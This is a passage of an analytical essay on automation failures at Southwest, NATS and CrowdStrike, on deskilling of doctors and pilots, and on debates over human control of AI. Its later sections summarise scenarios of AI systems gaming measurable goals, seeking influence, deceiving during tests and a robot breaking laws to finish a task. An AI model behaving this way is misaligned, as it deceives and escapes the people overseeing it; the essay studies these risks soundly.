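A winter storm disrupted flights in Denver and Chicago just before Christmas 2022. Southwest kept cancelling flights long after most other airlines had recovered, partly because its crew-scheduling system became overloaded, according to Fox Business' *Southwest Airlines reaches $140M settlement with DOT for 2022 holiday debacle*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports that Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers.

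A crew has to be at the right airport, qualified for the aircraft and within the legal limits on working hours. Ignoring those conditions, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match 50 crews with 50 flights. Southwest's software normally searched for a good match, but the cancellations kept changing where crews were, and the software could not keep up. Staff then tried to match crews and flights by hand, largely by phone, and fell behind too. Southwest caught up only after it cut its schedule to about a third of its normal size for several days.

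### UK air traffic control, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to two places that shared the same location code.

The plan was a valid one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. European software added extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sent the plan to NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control. NATS's software then looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, which ruled out the first two candidates. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

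The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It shut down, as its designers intended, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and shut down as well. All of this took about 20 seconds.

Staff could still type in flight plans at seven terminals, but they managed only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour. They spent most of that effort updating the details of aircraft already in the air. To keep traffic at a safe level, officials limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00 and 30 an hour by 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, but NATS reported no safety incidents as a direct result.

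Repairs took hours, partly because the engineer who had to restart the system was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The restart didn't help, because the same flight plan was still first in the queue. NATS waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

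On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. Part of the cause was that two parts of the software used different numbers of input fields. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* adds that CrowdStrike's program for checking such updates had a flaw that let the faulty file through.

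Experts told ABC News (2024) that someone had to fix each computer by hand. United Airlines repaired more than 26,000 computers and other devices this way, according to the Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage*.

Delta took longer to recover than its main rivals. It cancelled more than 1,400 flights on 20 July and more than 1,300 the next day, according to Cliffipedia's *2024 Delta Air Lines disruption*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that one of the airline's crew-tracking programs could not process so many changes. Even after repairing its computers, Delta still had to work out which crews could fly which aircraft. American Airlines gave much of the credit for its faster recovery to its crew-tracking software, which kept working. CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage* reports that Microsoft and CrowdStrike both said Delta had ignored their offers of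 help.

### Did AI fail?

Only the Southwest outage clearly involved narrow AI, because crew scheduling is a mathematical optimisation problem. The NATS software followed hand-written rules, so it counts as AI only in the broadest sense, and human controllers directed the aircraft throughout. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the fault was an ordinary programming error. Delta's slow recovery involved scheduling software, but that software was overwhelmed by too many changes after something else had failed.

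The outages are therefore better evidence of dependence on computers than on AI. They also only partly support Kurzweil's claim. Large parts of an industry did stop, but only for hours or days, and people kept passengers safe by running far fewer flights. The CrowdStrike failure came closest to what he described, because it hit thousands of organisations at once.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Southwest's schedulers and NATS's staff knew how to do the work by hand, but there was far too much of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people may also lose the skills to do such work.

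Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators also lose the practice that the easier tasks used to give them. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new temperature with a few adjustments. After years of only watching, the same person may overshoot, and then find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own correction.

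Operators who take over suddenly also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, which someone responding to an alarm has no time to do.

Operators can't solve this by watching more carefully, because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automation can also hide a growing fault. Suppose the tank with the automatic outlet valve springs a leak. The controller closes the valve a little to compensate, so the level stays on target and the operator sees nothing wrong. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully shut, and by then the leak is large.

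The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. When NATS's software failed, it had already processed over 15 million flight plans without this problem, and the senior engineer who finally joined the repair did not recognise the error message.

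### Do doctors get worse?

The best-known recent test of this idea comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The clinics used it on some days and switched it off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

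| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop of six percentage points. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience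 could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

The bottom row of the table gives the critics some support. Doctors found fewer adenomas than before even with AI on, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill alone would not obviously explain this drop, but a change in patients or workload could affect both groups. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also stayed almost the same, so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

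A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three periods. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Afterwards their rate was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

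Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks might search less thoroughly on a day without them, then readjust if the marks never come back. If so, the Polish result is weak evidence of permanent skill loss, but it suggests that doctors could perform worse in the first days of an outage.

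### Pilots, accountants and programmers

Thinking skills may fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls turned off.

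The 16 pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map, deciding which step came next and recognising failed instruments. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. None of them practised this kind of navigation. Performance on these tasks was linked to how much the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying, which suggests that actively supervising the automation may help preserve these skills.

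Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found less reassuring evidence about manual skills. When 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so automation is not the only possible cause. The two studies are compatible, because Casner's team counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation.

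The most direct evidence on whether people could take over from a failed system may come from accountants. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team followed a group of accountants who had used automated accounting software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

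Newcomers may never learn the skills, as Bainbridge feared. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The assistant was a general system rather than a narrow one, and a quiz taken right after one task is weak evidence about skills over a career. But people who take over in an outage need the kind of understanding the quiz tested.

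### What it costs to stay ready

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled practice with the AI turned off.

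The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the decline was real, this routine practice did not prevent it, and doctors may need training with feedback instead.

Practising without AI on real patients also means missing some adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If a clinic that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year turns the AI off for 100 of them, doctors will miss adenomas in about eight more patients. If outages affect another ten colonoscopies, and practice completely prevents a six-point decline in unaided detection, it will help fewer than one patient a year. Practice could still be worthwhile if it helped doctors notice the AI's mistakes. Using a simulator would avoid the harm to patients. Turning the AI off would also do little harm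 to patients of the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing measurable from it.

Keeping enough people to do all the work by hand is usually too expensive. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80 percent of the normal number of flight plans in the busiest seven months. The 2023 failure cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff could have prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also argued that typing in so many plans by hand would introduce dangerous errors, and the review panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified.

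A backup that runs different software would need fewer people. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but considered one too expensive for flight plans. CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages, which limits how many computers a bad file can reach. If it had sent the July 2024 file to 1 percent of the affected computers first and then waited, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. However, releasing in stages makes the other customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

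Organisations can also plan to stop safely instead of carrying on by hand. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Aircraft can't stop in the air, so air traffic control has to reduce traffic in stages, as NATS did. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

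### Skills people can afford to lose

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change in Poland as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and can pay more attention to others, such as inspecting the whole bowel. They compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the software is unavailable or wrong.

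The abilities people need depend largely on whether the work can wait. An exchange can halt trading and an airline can leave yesterday's fares on sale, so neither needs people who can match the software's speed. A warehouse can repeat last week's order, and a delivery driver can follow the old route and drive some extra miles. Pilots can't wait for a repair, so they need to be able to fly by hand, even if they do it in an emergency only once in a career. Someone whose insulin pump fails at night can't wait either, and needs to know how to calculate and inject a dose.

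## What does this delegation mean for the autonomy of machines and of people?

An airline still has some control over its pricing software if it can keep selling at yesterday's fares when the software fails, even if the software sets thousands of seat limits a day. People cite facts like these in two opposite arguments about more powerful AI.

The *handover argument* concludes that people are already losing control:

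1. Programs choose most share orders on some exchanges, and many seat limits and stock orders, without anyone approving each one.
2. Whatever chooses the actions in a sector controls that sector.
3. A system that controls a sector is autonomous.
4. An autonomous system pursues its own aims.
5. So people have begun to lose control to AI systems with aims of their own.

The *track-record argument* concludes that the fear is overblown:

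1. People have delegated such decisions to software for decades.
2. They have not lost control to it.
3. More capable AI will continue the same process.
4. So people will not lose control to more capable AI either.

The handover argument describes these systems fairly, although many automated share orders carry out a sale that a fund manager decided on. Its mistake is to equate control with choosing actions. A market maker's program chooses each quote, but people set its limits, can shut it down and answer for its trades.

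"Autonomous" has two senses here. A system has operational autonomy if it acts without approval, and goal autonomy if it can choose its own aims. The program in the Yokkaichi chemical plant controlled two valves for 35 days without an operator taking over, but it could not have chosen to make something other than butadiene, however long it ran.

The track-record argument relies on the same ambiguity. No trading or routing program has adopted aims of its own and defied its owners. But people have been unable to stop a system in time. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop their router, and two airline crews could not overcome MCAS.

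The record is also weak evidence about more general systems. A restocking program can't adopt its own aims, so decades without one doing so were equally likely whether or not some future AI will. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether a hypothesis is true or false doesn't change the odds on that hypothesis.

The record provides more evidence about people than about machines, such as how well people set limits and whether they correct their mistakes. The more careful arguments on both sides start from this evidence.

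### Losing influence without a takeover

The best argument that people could gradually lose control does not require machines with their own aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

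If AI did most of the work, states and companies would depend less on people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People without wages would have less to spend, and so less influence over what companies produce. They might try to protect their position through politics, but companies that profited from replacing them could use some of the profits to lobby.

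People could lose influence in this way while becoming richer, for example through government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford basic necessities.

Today's narrow systems play only a small part in this account. Kulveit and colleagues write that people have delegated "some small amount of choices" to algorithms for trading, logistics and product recommendations, but that individuals still guide most economic activity. So even these pessimists don't think AI already controls the economy.

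But narrow systems do show the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive the change. They predict that firms with strict human oversight will lose out to firms that hand more over to AI. For example, Alibaba would need about 400 people to review every order its restocking program makes. At an assumed 100,000 yuan a year each, these reviewers would cost 40 million yuan, three times what Alibaba expected the program to save in financing costs.

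*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason people might not notice the change. Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime rather than crime itself. An insurer's software, told to reduce complaints, could do so by refusing fewer valid claims or by making the complaint form harder to find. If hiding the form is cheaper, software that counts only complaints will hide it.

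People can fix a bad measure once they see the problem. Alibaba already uses stand-ins for costs it can't measure, and its staff can still tell when warehouses fill up. Christiano expects AI-run institutions to eventually become too complicated for people to correct this way, possibly without a clear moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay involves machines with their own aims. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to gain it. He did not know how often training would produce such systems. He feared that society would come to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together.

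*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism of any forecast, but the competitive pressure to use existing AI would remain even if progress paused.

Testing the theory is harder. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. A rise in automated trading would fit that description, but it would also fit harmless delegation. A better test would be whether people still succeed when they try to change course. So far they often do. US regulators tightened trading halts after the Flash Crash, and California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways within a week of the latest incidents.

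### Control without approving everything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for continued human control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm when organisations use it, which gives people many chances to intervene between a laboratory breakthrough and its effects.

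They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that approving every action rarely works, because the reviewer starts approving everything without real scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. But they regard approval as just one, extreme form of control. Organisations can also audit a system, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically at set limits. Where a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. Trading firms' order limits and Google's cooling constraints fit this description well.

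Narayanan and Kapoor also think that market forces mostly favour control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. They point to driverless cars, where the more cautious Waymo outlasted its rival Cruise. They admit that these forces worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm.

That exception matters for several narrow systems. A trading firm sees its losses the same day, and plane crashes are public. But a patient who never appeals a wrongful refusal of coverage costs the insurer nothing, so the insurer has little market incentive to fix its software.

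Employment figures partly support the view that people remain involved. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also has 55 percent more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, according to Prospect. But a hospital could employ more radiologists and still let software make more of the decisions, so headcount is only indirect evidence of control.

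Critics have argued that slow change is not necessarily safe. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change jobs slowly, but thinks it poses unusual dangers, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that governments should strengthen defences rather than restrict the technology.

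Another objection is that people could keep formal control but stop using it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum post about an interview with Narayanan, describes a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always accepted the AI's advice would still have the formal power to overrule it, much as Cigna's doctors could have opened a patient's file.

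The blogger Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor neglect *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI builds a better one. They reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the computer. Clinical trials, for instance, take years however clever the drug's designer is. But by July 2026 Narayanan had added a condition, saying in the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. This is more cautious than the track-record argument, which depends on the pattern continuing.

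Much of the disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from failures, as regulators did after the Flash Crash and the 737 MAX crashes. People can learn this way only if they can see the failure and recover from it, and in Christiano's scenario they can do neither.

### Automation, assistance and autonomy

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, argues that current AI will not develop a will of its own. He distinguishes three kinds of AI. *Cognitive automation* puts human skills and concepts into software through written rules or labelled examples. *Cognitive assistance* uses the same technology to help people understand things and make better decisions. *Cognitive autonomy* would mean artificial minds that set their own goals and adapt to situations their makers never foresaw, and Chollet thinks better automation will not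 lead to it.

Chollet's claim that AI can't adapt to situations it wasn't designed for fits narrow systems well. When Britain's flight-plan software encountered two places with the same code, it could only shut down, because nobody had prepared it for that case. But Chollet was writing when Cruise's driverless taxis were still in private testing, and his claim is now out of date for AI as a whole, because AI agents work out their own steps for tasks that nobody programmed individually.

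Chollet's idea of autonomy also combines adapting to surprises with setting one's own goals. An agent might adapt to many kinds of surprises while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it, as a good employee does. Greater adaptability therefore doesn't show that AI has goal autonomy, but it does weaken the case for calling all AI mere automation.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a test of control that does not require a person to approve every action. Under this test, a system must meet two conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed them for autonomous weapons but intended them to apply more widely.

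Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must do so reliably, not by luck. The test for this is borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system would detect children near a target if there were any, and would not report any if there were none.

One image classifier was accurate on its original photographs but failed this kind of test. It had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

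Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, and the commander overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

The program that sold $4.1 billion of futures before the Flash Crash fails the tracking condition. A responsible seller has reason to slow down when buyers disappear, both to get a fair price and to avoid harming others. But the program responded only to trading volume, so it kept selling as buyers left. It comes closer to meeting the tracing condition, since staff chose its target and could have known that it ignored price.

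The market as a whole is harder to trace, because no one could have predicted how all the trading programs would react to one another. Circuit breakers improve tracking by making the market respond to one thing regulators care about, an extreme price move, whatever its cause. They don't help anyone understand how the programs interact.

Doctors wanted Epic's sepsis alert to find patients whose sepsis they had not yet noticed, but it relied partly on their own orders for antibiotics, much as the image classifier relied on the snow behind the wolves. It was also doubtful that the alert met the tracing condition, because Epic's developers knew how it worked, while the doctors responsible for the patients might not have known its limits. The University of Michigan's test helped by showing hospital staff how often the alert failed.

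The automatic eye test for diabetics comes closer to meeting both conditions than the sepsis alert does, even though no doctor checks the test's results and a doctor made every treatment decision after a sepsis alert. The eye test responds to the signs of damage that matter to an eye doctor, though not to other eye diseases. Its maker studied its errors and accepts liability for them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their conditions leave room for disagreement about whose reasons a system should track and how reliably. They also accept that a system can be under human control and still do wrong. Cigna's list of approved tests, for example, could treat patients unfairly and still meet both conditions if it did what the company's managers intended and they understood its effects.

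### What changes with AI agents

Competition on speed is likely to push AI agents towards acting without approval, as it pushed trading programs. A bank that checks every payment its agent makes will be slower than one that checks only the largest. People's work then moves from judging single decisions to designing the system, which means setting its limits, testing it and deciding when it must refer a decision to a person. Narayanan's keynote compares future office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting.

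Other safeguards worked because the systems were narrow. The trading programs the Dutch regulator studied could only send, change or cancel orders, so firms could check every order against a few limits. An agent that takes ten steps and chooses one of 20 tools at each step can follow about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) different sequences, before counting what it does with each tool.

Harm may also come from a combination of actions. In an example from *AI as Normal Technology*, an attacker uses AI to find personal details on social media and write a persuasive email. Each step could be innocent, so limits on single actions would not stop the fraud. Restricting the agent's tools would still help, for example by preventing it from sending email.

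Agents can also be less predictable than narrow programs. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70 percent of its tasks, a company can give it those and keep the rest for people, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything. *What will be left for us to work on?* reports that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while measures of reliability such as consistency improved by only five or ten percentage points.

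Narayanan therefore argues that an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run automatically. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is consistent with this. The trial uses language models, a general technology, to do risky work with little supervision, but Utah has made this safer by allowing the system only to renew existing prescriptions.

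The largest difference is that people wrote the trading programs' targets and possible actions, while an agent gets a task in ordinary language and sets its own intermediate goals. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that, when told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argue that such a system would fail early tests and never get more important work.

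This argument is convincing for a clumsy robot but less so for an agent that behaves well only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which they consider a manageable engineering problem. Christiano thought harsher tests might just teach influence-seeking systems to look better. The history of narrow AI can't settle this disagreement, because a program that can only send, change or cancel orders can't pretend to have different goals.

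### People who can't find out why

Machines can reduce people's control over their own lives without having any aims of their own. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He models this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Even if an algorithm made better decisions about welfare payments than officials do, citizens who could not follow its reasoning would have less chance to take part in those decisions. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or accommodating them would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

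Danaher was writing about public authorities, so applying his argument to airlines requires an extra step. A passenger who dislikes an unexplained fare can try another airline. But this helps little if only one airline flies the route, and less than it seems to if all the airlines use similar pricing software.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that secrecy makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. This helps explain why a patient usually has a stronger complaint than a passenger. Nobody has a right to a $260 fare, so a passenger who can't learn why the price is $340 has lost money but may not have suffered an injustice. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a test often has a right to appeal, and can't appeal effectively without knowing why the insurer refused.

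Rights don't cover everything that matters to autonomy, though. Travellers find it harder to plan a trip if they can't tell whether tomorrow's fare will be higher. A UPS driver who must follow the software's route has less say over the working day, even if UPS has the right to choose the route.

Automation can also give people choices they would not otherwise have. The eye test lets people with diabetes get a diagnosis without visiting a specialist, and an automated insulin pump frees its user to think about other things. Chollet sees the most potential in this general kind of assistance, AI that "you could use like an extension of your own mind".

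Insulin pump users can see their glucose readings and turn the automation off, but patients can't turn off their insurer's software. They may be able to use AI to challenge its decisions. Narayanan points out that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file. This helps only patients who know they have something to challenge, and Cigna expected few to appeal.
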